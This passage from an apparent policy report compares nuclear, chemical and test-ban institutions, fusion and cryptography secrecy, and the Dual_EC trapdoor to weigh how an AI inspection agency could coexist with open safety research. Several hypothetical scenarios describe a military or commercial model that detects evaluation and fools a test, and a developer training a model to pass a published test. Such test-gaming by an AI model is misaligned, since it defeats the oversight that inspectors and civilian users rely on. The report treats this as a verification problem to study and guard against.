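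The wall also depends on money. Under the Statute, all members share the cost of safeguards on a scale modelled on United Nations dues. Charges are supposed to cover equipment and materials for projects, with voluntary contributions making up any shortfall, but in practice most technical cooperation relies on voluntary money. Inspections therefore have steadier funding than technical cooperation. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would leave its open research dependent on donors, who could cut funding during a dispute over inspections without changing any rule on publication.

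There is no wall at the top. One Director General runs both departments, and the same Board approves projects and receives reports of violations. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of its 35 members hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. The Board can use one function to punish failures in the other. In 2007, after the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran, the Board suspended or limited about twenty technical projects there.

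A harder case came up in 2008, while inspectors were investigating a site in Syria that Israel had bombed the year before. The United States said the site had housed a secret reactor. When Syria asked the agency to help it study locations for a nuclear power station, the United States and some of its allies objected. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, replied that an unproven suspicion was no ground for refusing help, and the Board let the project go ahead. Separate departments handled the investigation and the request, but governments still linked the two. Scientists at an AI agency with internal walls should expect similar objections if they want to work with colleagues in a country under investigation.

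### Chemical secrets that belong to the inspected state

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its designers modeled it on the IAEA but wrote much more of the internal wall into the treaty itself. The Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers data handling, staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and breaches of confidentiality.

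The annex gives the inspected state a great deal of control over its data. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, and the Director-General can designate other information as confidential. Staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The organisation may publish general information about how the treaty is working if its member governments approve, but it normally needs a state's consent to publish details about that state. A special commission settles disputes between a member and the organisation over leaks.

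For an AI researcher, the five-year rule could be the most worrying of these. Someone who spent two years inspecting military models might be unsure until the end of the decade which ideas were safe to use in a paper. Much of what they learned would be tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down or leave behind when they change jobs.

The OPCW has two ways of using outside science without giving away secrets. The first is its Scientific Advisory Board, whose 25 independent experts advise the Director-General on how new chemistry affects the treaty. They can do much of this from published research and their own experience, and the organisation publishes their reports. The experts mostly supply the inspectorate with scientific knowledge and learn little about what inspectors find.

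The second is a network of outside laboratories. When inspectors need a sample analysed away from the site, the treaty requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse it. The organisation codes the samples so that the chemists can identify a compound without knowing where it came from. An AI inspectorate could try the same with transcripts of a model's behaviour, asking outside researchers to judge whether the model had detected that it was being tested. This would work less well because a transcript from a targeting model may reveal much more about its owner than a chemical sample does, including the model's language, its sensors and the kind of enemy it is built to target.

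The Convention also requires members to allow the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for peaceful purposes. A separate division of the OPCW trains chemists and supports research, mainly in developing countries. Members fund the organisation on a scale based on UN dues. The budget must list verification costs in a separate chapter, so governments can see whether one job is growing at the other's expense. States that possess chemical weapons normally also pay for the inspectors who check their destruction.

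In 2021 the OPCW's members punished Syria for using chemical weapons by suspending its right to vote and hold office in the organisation, but they did not make access to peaceful chemistry part of the penalty. The IAEA's founders, by contrast, had allowed the agency to withdraw help from a state that broke the rules. A charter for a walled AI agency could make the OPCW's choice in advance, by listing the penalties for a military violation and not including loss of access to civilian research.

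### Test-ban data for every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, so a Preparatory Commission in Vienna runs its monitoring network. More than 300 stations around the world detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, and every member state can receive the raw data and the centre's analysis. Members pay for the system on a scale based on UN dues.

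The main wall here separates measuring from accusing. The data centre can report when and where the ground shook and whether the signal looks like an earthquake. The governments decide whether it was a nuclear test. The scientists in Vienna therefore never have to announce that a member has broken the treaty, and a government that distrusts their analysis can do its own.

Civilian users had to wait for access because governments had to vote for each new group of users, even though the treaty specifies that nothing in it restricts the exchange of data for scientific purposes. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 prompted the first vote. It killed more than 220,000 people, and the network had recorded the earthquake that caused it. In 2005 the members agreed to send data to tsunami warning centres on a trial basis, and in 2006 they made the arrangement permanent for centres that UNESCO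 recognises. Researchers later gained free access to archived data by signing a contract.

States can also stop sending data. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several monitoring stations in Russia that detect radioactive material stopped transmitting, while stations in other countries kept recording. Russian officials said that transmission was voluntary, which was true while the treaty was not in force.

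This is the most open of the three bodies and the hardest to copy for AI. Shock waves from an underground explosion cross borders, so a state can't stop its neighbours from measuring them, but the owner of a military model keeps the only record of what it did. Open monitoring might work for the size and power use of data centres, but not for a model's behaviour.

### Whether the help ends up in weapons

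Another objection is that the helping department could make weapons more likely even if the walls stop the inspectors' information from leaking. A state can keep its promise about a particular reactor and still use the engineers who trained on it to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann concluded that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

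Those agreements were between governments, so they don't show what happens when one body both inspects and gives help. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier studies had left out. The paper found that states that received the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and separating plutonium from used fuel, which can also produce material for a bomb. Much of the agency's other help goes to medicine and farming, so the finding is a reason to worry about the fuel-cycle help but a weak reason to close the whole programme.

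An obvious reply is that states which already want a bomb have more reason to ask for help. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 10 states out of 100 want nuclear weapons and 8 of them seek civilian assistance, while 30 of the other 90 seek it for ordinary reasons. Suppose also that all who ask receive help, and that the help has no effect on anyone's plans. Then:

Weapons-seekers among recipients: 8 / 38 ≈ 21%

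Weapons-seekers among the rest: 2 / 62 ≈ 3%

Recipients look about six and a half times as likely to want a bomb, although the help changed nothing.

Suppliers' choices may add to the distortion. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little support for the claim that concern about proliferation explains who supplies whom. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his later book, suppliers hope to strengthen allies, limit their adversaries' influence and secure oil. States that matter to great powers in these ways often live in dangerous regions, and might have wanted a bomb anyway. Statistical controls for wealth and rivalry reduce this problem but can't remove it, because no dataset records what a government privately intended when it asked for a reactor.

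Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to start weapons programmes. The data covered 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. The counts of new weapons programmes below are calculated from Miller's percentages.

| Country's situation | Observations | New weapons programmes | Chance per year |
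|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with working reactors were slightly less likely than others to seek a bomb. Countries with reactors either working or under construction were more than twice as likely to seek one, but that result rests on four cases. One of them is Iran, whose power programme was dormant when its weapons programme began, and without Iran the link is no longer close to statistically significant. Miller then ran nine models, most of which controlled for industry, wealth or politics. In seven of them, nuclear power was associated with less proliferation, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

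Miller admits that the tests have little statistical power because these events are so rare. The study also does not refute Brown and Kaplow's finding, because it counts power stations rather than assistance and deliberately omits research reactors. A country can get help with the fuel cycle and never build a power station. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements about nuclear power without starting to build a reactor.

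Miller's explanation matters more for institutional design than the averages do. A civilian programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to notice, because it brings in foreign suppliers and inspectors and attracts the attention of intelligence agencies. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, since thirty-one countries had working power programmes but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. States that wanted to hide a weapons programme often avoided the civilian route. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a bomb by the 1990s would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret, and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War ended the effort.

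This defence of combining help with inspection creates a problem for the walls, because civilian cooperation restrains proliferation partly through what outsiders learn from it. If visiting scientists report what they notice, the inspectorate gains, but their hosts will start to see them as informants. Staying silent would protect the scientific exchange but do less for arms control. An AI agency with internal walls would have to choose one policy, and its researchers would want to know which before they travelled.

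Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons, which is the opposite of the usual fear. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) argues that the overlap between civilian and military technology can be useful, because a state caught breaking the rules can return to compliance more easily if it can pretend it never left. The drawback is that inspectors may never learn what the state had been doing, which makes it harder to monitor later.

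Ending the help would also have drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) warned that tighter limits on nuclear trade could provoke a backlash from developing countries that see access to the technology as their right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The statistics may also be out of date. Kaplow later built models of proliferation on data from one period, tested them on others, and found that the causes had shifted over time.

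The evidence supports a limited worry. Help with the most sensitive technology is associated with weapons programmes, though selection may explain some or all of the link. For AI, the closest equivalent to the fuel cycle may be hands-on help with training and adapting advanced models, which a defence ministry could use at once. Teaching people to run a published safety test is probably further from a weapon, although a ministry could use that too. An agency that took Brown and Kaplow's result seriously would restrict hands-on help with models, and researchers would see this as a loss of openness even though no inspector's secret was at stake.

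### The same test in three institutions

Suppose a researcher improves the test for whether a model behaves differently under evaluation, and finds that a commercial model passes only because it detects that it is being tested. A few months later, an inspector runs the same test on a military model and gets the same result. Where the researcher and the inspector work determines what happens to their findings.

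| | Merged body | Walled body | Two separate bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the commercial result first | All staff, including inspectors | The research department | The researcher's own institution |
| When others see it | After a security review | When the authors are ready, if the charter protects them | When the authors are ready |
| Who can block publication | The director, and in practice the inspected states | The director, unless the charter forbids it | The researcher's employer, funder or government |
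| Who sees the military result | Inspectors, researchers and member governments | Inspectors, the director and member governments | The inspectorate and its member governments |
| Whether researchers learn that the military model fooled the test | Yes, but they can't publish it | Only if the director finds a safe way to tell them | Probably not |

The main problem in a merged body is that anyone who has seen inspection data might include some of it in a paper by accident, so someone has to check every paper. If the staff write 40 papers a year and the security office can clear two a month, 16 papers will be waiting after a year, and the last of them will take another eight months to come out. A test of current models may be obsolete by then, even though nobody has censored anything. In a walled body, perhaps only four of the 40 papers would draw on inspections and need checking, so the same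 office would have no queue.

The merged body has one advantage over separate institutions. When a military model fools a test, the person who wrote the test finds out immediately and can start repairing it the same day.

An institution with internal walls gives up most of that. It also does less to relieve the shortage of experts, because it has to hire two people who understand how models recognise tests, one for each department. The departments can still share published methods, buildings and computing power, but each has to make its own judgements.

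After the military result, the director of the walled body knows that the test its researchers recommend to hospitals and companies is unreliable. A warning would protect civilian users, but it might also reveal that an inspected state has a model that can fool inspectors. Even if the institution withdrew the test without explanation, other governments could infer this from the timing, for example if the withdrawal came a week after a visit to a particular base.

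It would help with that if the researchers replaced part of the test every six months whatever had happened, because a change would then reveal little about the latest inspection. The inspectors could warn the researchers that one component needed replacing without naming the model or the state. But civilian users might rely on a broken component for up to six months.

The IAEA's Director General is the one official who can see everything on both sides, and a charter that let such a person control publication would weaken the separation between the two. It would be safer to let a civilian paper appear after, say, 30 days unless a reviewer could identify specific inspection data in it. An inspected state could keep its veto over its own data, as in the chemical treaty, but not over a method that researchers had developed without that data. The charter should also be hard to amend. Two-thirds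 of the IAEA's members can change its Statute for everyone, whereas CERN's members have to agree unanimously.

Two separate bodies need fewer of these clauses. The university publishes when it likes, and the inspectorate reads the paper on the same day as everyone else, including developers who want to defeat the test. No treaty official can hold the paper back, although the researcher's own government might still classify it if it funded the work or controlled the data.

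The weakness of this arrangement is that an inspectorate which discovers the fault has no duty to tell the university, and its confidentiality rules may forbid it to. It might quietly build a better test for its own use while hospitals kept relying on the old one. The two bodies could agree that the inspectorate will send coded transcripts to outside researchers or issue warnings on a fixed timetable. But someone at the inspectorate would still have to decide what was safe to release. That person would face much the same choice as the director of the walled body, with less reason to care about the hospitals.

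## Does secrecy spread from weapons work to open research?

Internal walls between civilian and military work are justified only if military secrecy would otherwise spread to civilian research. Supporters and opponents of a joint institution make confident predictions about this, which we can partly test against history. Fusion energy, seismology and cryptography have had close ties to weapons or spying for decades, and governments have treated them very differently.

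### Two kinds of fusion research

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel must be extremely hot, and researchers confine it in two main ways. In magnetic fusion, magnetic fields keep a hot gas of charged particles, called a plasma, away from the walls of a machine. In inertial fusion, lasers or particle beams compress a small capsule of fuel so quickly that the fuel burns before it flies apart.

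The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began its magnetic fusion work in secret under the name Project Sherwood. The Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), a list of declassification decisions since 1946, shows how quickly that secrecy ended. In 1955 the Commission declassified the project's existence and locations. In 1957 it released much of the theory and some older experiments, but held back any heating method that would be a significant step towards a reactor. In 1958 it opened the whole project except for devices with a weapons application, and in 1959 it released "all information on controlled fusion".

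The main decisions came around a United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva in September 1958. The Commission cleared one of its experimental machines, the Astron, for exhibition there, and the conference proceedings included two volumes on fusion. Rival countries could then check each other's results. In 1969 British physicists took laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet machine, the T-3 tokamak, reached the temperature its builders had claimed.

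Inertial fusion took more than thirty years to open. These are some of the main decisions on the Department's list:

| Year | What US officials opened | What they still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Research on lasers of up to 100 gigawatts and 1 kilojoule per pulse | Stronger lasers, and any use of a laser that ignited fusion fuel |
| 1972 | The idea of imploding a uniform pellet with laser light | The design of layered pellets, until 1974 |
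| 1979 | The fact that some targets trap radiation and use it to compress separate fuel | Until 1983, even the fact that designers of such targets usually consider symmetry |
| 1990 | Sketches of these targets without dimensions | Most results for larger capsules |
| 1993 | Most information on laboratory targets, up to set limits of size, energy and temperature | Work tied to weapons, and most results from classified computer codes |
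| 1998 | Data on some capsules from experiments that used nuclear explosions | The same data for capsules that were still secret |

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, could describe their progress only in general terms during most of this period. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that researchers from Japan, Germany and elsewhere were now learning more details. The Department's announcement acknowledged that foreign scientists were publishing work that often duplicated secret American results. Because of secrecy, the Americans had lost credit for those results and foreign scientists had spent time duplicating them, yet the knowledge had spread anyway.

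Publication followed quickly once the rules changed. Lindl's *Development of the indirect-drive approach to inertial confinement fusion* (1995) reviewed Livermore's approach. According to a notice reproduced in Sublette's *Review of ICF Article*, the review is 90 pages long, and much of the material on target design had been secret until about a year earlier.

### Whether the place or the subject mattered more

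Inertial fusion shared a laboratory with weapons, but it is also much closer to weapons physics, and either fact could explain why it stayed secret. In a hydrogen bomb, X-rays from a fission explosion compress a separate stage of fusion fuel. In the approach that Lindl reviewed, a laser heats the inside of a metal cavity, which gives off X-rays that compress a capsule. Nuckolls (2021), in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*, traces the field to hydrogen-bomb work at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory. Because the two kinds of fusion differed in both subject and housing, comparing them cannot fully separate the two causes.

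Some evidence suggests that the subject of research affected secrecy more than the laboratory did. Los Alamos and Livermore also did magnetic fusion research, and sharing a laboratory with bomb designers did not keep this work secret. The Astron was a Livermore machine, and Los Alamos built two of the early experiments that the Commission released in 1957.

Inertial fusion attracted official attention even outside the weapons laboratories. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked as a government contractor, and his business partner Siegel wanted to develop laser fusion commercially. According to Scienceline (2015), officials worried that the idea was too similar to the secret design of the hydrogen bomb and suspected Brueckner of profiting from government knowledge. The partners thought they were first and had no way of knowing that John Nuckolls had been working on a different approach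 at Livermore since 1960. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that Brueckner's patent filings later led officials to declassify earlier work by Nuckolls.

The AEC's written rules also classified research by subject. Under *Classification Bulletin WNP-28* (1969), compressing a plasma with electromagnetic fields alone was unclassified, while compressing it with the pressure of moving solid material was secret. The rule was the same for scientists at Livermore and at universities.

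Putting alignment research in a separate institution may not protect it from secrecy, because secrecy rules can apply to a subject wherever it is studied. But atomic secrets are an unusual case in American law. The Atomic Energy Act covers all data on the design of atomic weapons, whoever produced it, while the ordinary classification rules in Executive Order 13526 apply only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A privately funded alignment result is therefore harder to classify than laser fusion was. Researchers could lose some of that protection by moving into a government body that also handles weapons.

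Secrecy also spread through tools shared within a laboratory. Livermore's fusion scientists used computer codes with links to weapons design. Under the 1990 rules, they could publish how far some capsules had shrunk if they had measured it in an experiment, but not if they had calculated it. Officials declassified most of the field in 1993 but still kept detailed results produced by classified codes secret, even for targets that were otherwise unclassified. An AI institute could have the same problem if its civilian researchers used a test that its inspectors had improved with military data.

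Some rules also made research secret when it succeeded. The 1964 laser rule applied to any experiment that ignited fusion fuel. A 1967 rule left most new methods of separating isotopes unclassified until they showed a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of nuclear material, then made all further work secret. A similar rule for AI would let researchers publish a method for controlling a model only if the method failed.

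### A military network that opened a science

Seismology is the best evidence that security money can make a science more open. Before about 1960, only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised it. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that their records were mostly on paper and that outsiders rarely saw them. American spending on the subject was about $0.7 million a year.

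Governments needed seismologists to help them ban nuclear tests, because underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the Earth and an inspector has to tell them apart. When experts from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss how to do this, they had data from only one suitable explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced that no station more than 250 miles away detected Rainier. It raised the figure to about 2,300 miles after an outcry from scientists who knew the first figure was wrong.

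According to IRIS, a consortium of US universities, an American government panel recommended re-equipping seismic stations around the world and spending $18 million a year. The Defense Department paid for the resulting research programme, Vela Uniform, whose best-known product was the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network.

The National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* describes a network that originally had 123 stations, mostly at institutions that already studied earthquakes or seemed likely to. Each station had six seismometers, an accurate clock and a standard way of calibrating its records, so that a scientist could compare a tremor in Peru with one in Japan. By 1967 the military's Vela Uniform program had contributed about $9 million, roughly half the total, while American institutions had contributed more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps $6.5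 million.

The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, installed and managed the stations, and a committee of the National Research Council guided their design. The stations recorded on photographic paper, and a central office distributed microfilm copies of the records. Both American and foreign scientists used them.

The results were useful for much more than bomb detection. During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of the locations both rose by a factor of three to five. Seismologists needed readings from many directions to work out which way the ground had slipped in an earthquake, and inconsistencies in these calculations fell from about 20% to less than 1% with the new data. The improved calculations became some of the main evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates.

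The Defense Department had practical reasons to allow this. Its analysts could recognise a bomb only if they understood what ordinary earthquakes looked like from many places, and academic seismologists were the people most likely to find out. The network also needed land and staff in dozens of countries, whose scientists had more reason to help if they could use the records. Sharing earthquake records also revealed nothing about how to build an American warhead.

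Some things did stay secret. *Seismograph diplomacy* (Lund Jacobsen, 2020) found that the United States presented the network to its hosts as an advance in basic seismology and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose. The US Air Force kept the data from its separate detection network secret. The government also classified the power of some nuclear tests, even when outsiders had worked it out from seismic measurements, and released those estimates only in 1998.

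The network was also far from worldwide. Eastern Bloc countries turned down invitations, and China, France and French-speaking African countries didn't take part. The hidden purpose may have put some of them off, but Cold War politics alone could explain their absence. The network made data open within most of the non-communist world but didn't produce joint work between the two sides whose tests it was supposed to monitor.

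The open data didn't settle arguments about a test ban either. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a seismologist recalls that defence research officials resisted the idea that seismology could detect tests. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude in *The politics of verification* that the test-ban negotiations of the 1980s showed how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends. But academics with their own data could at least challenge the officials, and several did so in Congress.

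The network's worst problem was money. Civilian science had come to depend on Vela Uniform, which could end its support once its own needs were met. Vela Uniform began to withdraw funding in the late 1960s, and no civilian agency fully replaced it. By the mid-1970s, technicians had not visited three-quarters of the stations for five years, and the quality of the records was falling. Proper operation would have cost at least $860,000 a year, a small sum by military standards.

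The two uses remained linked after that crisis. The National Science Foundation and the US Geological Survey support today's Global Seismographic Network, and some of its stations also send data to the test-ban organisation in Vienna, according to Project IDA's *Project Funding and Affiliated Organizations*.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptography, the science of codes, is a harder case because the military wants good codes for itself and weak ones for its enemies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. For most of the Cold War it had little competition from universities, but in the 1970s academics began to publish powerful new methods.

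*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that in 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. He gave only a home address, and a Senate committee found that he had acted alone. The symposium went ahead, but some professors presented their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

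George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, got a more direct order. After he applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office gave no reason or end date for the order, and cancelled it in June 1978 after widespread protests.

In 1980 the NSA also told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of research proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest would seriously harm national security. It suggested that both discuss funding with the NSA instead. The Foundation funded them anyway, but Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and hold it back for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated its own.

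To end these disputes, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group of scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead it recommended a voluntary trial:

1. Authors would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
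2. The NSA would return it promptly, explaining any request for changes or delay as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal could ignore the result.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers this way. It raised concerns about two of them, and in both cases everyone involved accepted the outcome. The review was mild, and it added little delay because journals were assessing the papers anyway.

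The low number of objections is encouraging, but it excludes researchers who avoided sensitive subjects or never submitted their papers. Davida, a member of the study group, voted against the scheme and warned that it could lead to compulsory controls. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* argues that the voluntary system failed. The NSA had doubts too, fearing that a major breakthrough might slip into print because security review and journal review ran at the same time.

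Other restrictions continued outside the scheme. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports conflicts over review clauses in research contracts, limits on contact with foreign visitors and NSA review of conference material. Export rules covered technical data as well as devices, so even a talk in the United States could count as an export if foreigners might hear it. Researchers could therefore have trouble discussing even cleared papers with foreign colleagues.

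Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work because it used cryptography itself. AI safety has many more researchers. A security office that reviewed their papers would need staff who understood alignment, and few people do.

### The Dual_EC random number standard

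The NSA's influence on a published standard did more damage than the scheme for reviewing what academics could publish. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that now houses the US government's AI centre, writes cryptographic standards for federal agencies. Companies and foreign organisations use them too. By law, NIST must consult the NSA when developing them.

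In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random-looking numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can usually break the encryption. The NSA had contributed one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. People can multiply a point by a number easily, but it is extremely hard to work backwards from the answer to the number. At each step the generator has a secret number *s*, and does two things:

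output = most of the digits of *x*(*sQ*)

next secret = *x*(*sP*)

Here *x* means the first coordinate of a point. An outsider who sees the output should not be able to find the next secret. But suppose that whoever chose the points made *P* equal to *dQ*, and kept the number *d*. That person can reconstruct *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next secret, so the person can predict everything the generator produces from then on. This kind of hidden way in is called a trapdoor. The most common version of the generator dropped 16 bits from each output, which left only 65,536 (2¹⁶) possibilities to try.

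Researchers noticed in 2005 that a trapdoor was possible. In 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased, a basic fault in a random number generator. Dropping more digits would have fixed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA argued that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST added a method for choosing other points, but it still recommended the original *P* and *Q*, and products had to include them to pass its validation tests.

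In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed an NSA programme to influence standards and insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC. By then, more than 50 NIST-validated cryptographic modules included it, and some versions of a widely sold software library used it by default.

NIST then asked for an outside review. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) drew on seven experts, including Rivest, whose grant the NSA had tried to take over in 1980. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, judged it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgement. NIST staff told the panel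 that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

The panel also examined the agreements between NIST and the NSA. Under a 1989 memorandum, a joint working group reviewed NIST's security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies couldn't settle a dispute within 60 days, either could refer it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could take no action until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought it would have been inappropriate if this gave the NSA an effective veto. A 2010 version of the memorandum dropped the dispute procedure but kept the early review. NIST also had not always named the NSA staff who contributed to its standards, because the NSA's pre-publication review took too long.

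The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2015) replied that it had removed Dual_EC from the draft standard. It promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to let people appeal if it broke its own procedures. It also planned to hold open competitions where experts had not agreed on a method, spend another $6 million on cryptography and revise its memorandum with the NSA.

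These changes address the main weakness, which was that NIST relied on an agency with different interests and lacked the expertise to check that agency's work. They did not remove NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA. NIST was a separate civilian agency with as much control over its publications as a charter could reasonably give it, and it still published something that an intelligence agency had probably sabotaged.

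### When secrecy spread and when it didn't

The five signs of research sharing give different results for each field:

| | Magnetic fusion after 1959 | Inertial fusion before 1994 | Seismograph network | Cryptography papers from 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How much appeared** | Nearly everything | General results, but few target designs | Station records, but not some estimates of test size | Nearly all the papers reviewed |
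| **Delay** | None from classification | Years or decades | Time to copy the records | Little beyond journal review |
| **Who could take part** | Scientists from rival blocs | Only people with clearance, for secret work | Hosts in most non-communist countries | Some limits on foreign contacts |
| **Data exchange with rivals** | Yes | Little on target design | No Soviet stations | Restricted by export rules |
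| **Who could block release** | Officials, for weapons applications | Officials, for much of the field | Station hosts, or funders who stopped paying | Authors had the last word under the scheme |

Secrecy spread most where a civilian result would also help someone build a weapon. It also spread through shared tools, such as Livermore's classified computer codes. It spread least where the military needed outsiders to do the research, as in seismology, or where officials had a narrow rule about what to withhold, as in magnetic fusion. Voluntary review caused little delay as long as few papers raised concerns and authors could refuse changes. Three fields are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the conditions often occurred together.

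By these standards, a test for whether a model behaves differently under evaluation is a mixed case. Inspectors would benefit if many outside groups tried the test on many models, just as the Defense Department benefited from academic work on earthquakes. But a developer can train a model to pass a published test, a problem that earthquake research doesn't have. Methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably are closer to inertial fusion, because an army could use them directly.

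Four of the five signs would have missed the problem with Dual_EC. NIST published the standard without unusual delay, foreigners could read it, and outside researchers found its faults. Only the sign about who can block a release would have indicated a problem, and even that wouldn't have revealed who had chosen *P* and *Q*, or why NIST kept them. A joint AI institute could publish all its safety tests and still lose researchers' trust if its military side had secretly weakened one of them. To guard against this, the institute would have to publish who proposed each part of a test and how it answered objections, and let outsiders replace any part whose origin it couldn't explain.

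## Do states still trust a technical body that handles intelligence?

The NSA damaged NIST's reputation through a public standard, but an arms inspectorate can lose trust over things outsiders never see. It learns secrets about the states it inspects, and it often needs tips from the intelligence services of their rivals. An inspected state then has to worry that the inspectorate is passing its secrets to those services in return.

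The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq in the 1990s, lost the trust of some states over its handling of intelligence. Yet governments have since given the IAEA more intelligence. Both cases are relevant to an AI body that would receive sensitive material from rival states.

### Why inspectors in Iraq needed spies

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. According to a report from the Washington Institute, the Council set broad policy and let UNSCOM, which had independent funding, decide how to carry it out.

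Iraq hid much of what UNSCOM was looking for, and went on denying that it had a biological weapons programme after admitting to others. Inspectors needed to know which buildings to search, and the UN had no staff who could tell them. So UNSCOM borrowed specialists from governments to read spy-plane photographs. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led many of the searches, explains in an interview for Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that the people who do this for a living work for governments.

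In 1999 TIME used interviews with intelligence and military officials to reconstruct how this help grew:

1. In 1992 the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane with its crew, and supplied satellite photographs. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM from 1997, said that at least 40 other countries also helped. Russia sent a senior KGB officer.
2. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and revealed that the units hiding the weapons programmes also guarded the president. Israel's intelligence service then provided radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. British analysts went through thousands of hours of recordings, 99% of them useless.
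3. By the end of 1997 Butler and his colleagues feared that an Iraqi search would expose the people carrying the scanners. In March 1998 American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and hid automatic listening devices there. The signals went by satellite to the NSA's headquarters.

The last step gave an American intelligence agency control of the information. Inspectors had carried the earlier scanners themselves, but the new devices sent their recordings straight to the agency, which decided what was relevant.

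Ritter argues that none of the authorised work was espionage, because everyone on the teams answered to UNSCOM's head. That defence works only if the head knows what everyone is doing.

### What came out in 1999

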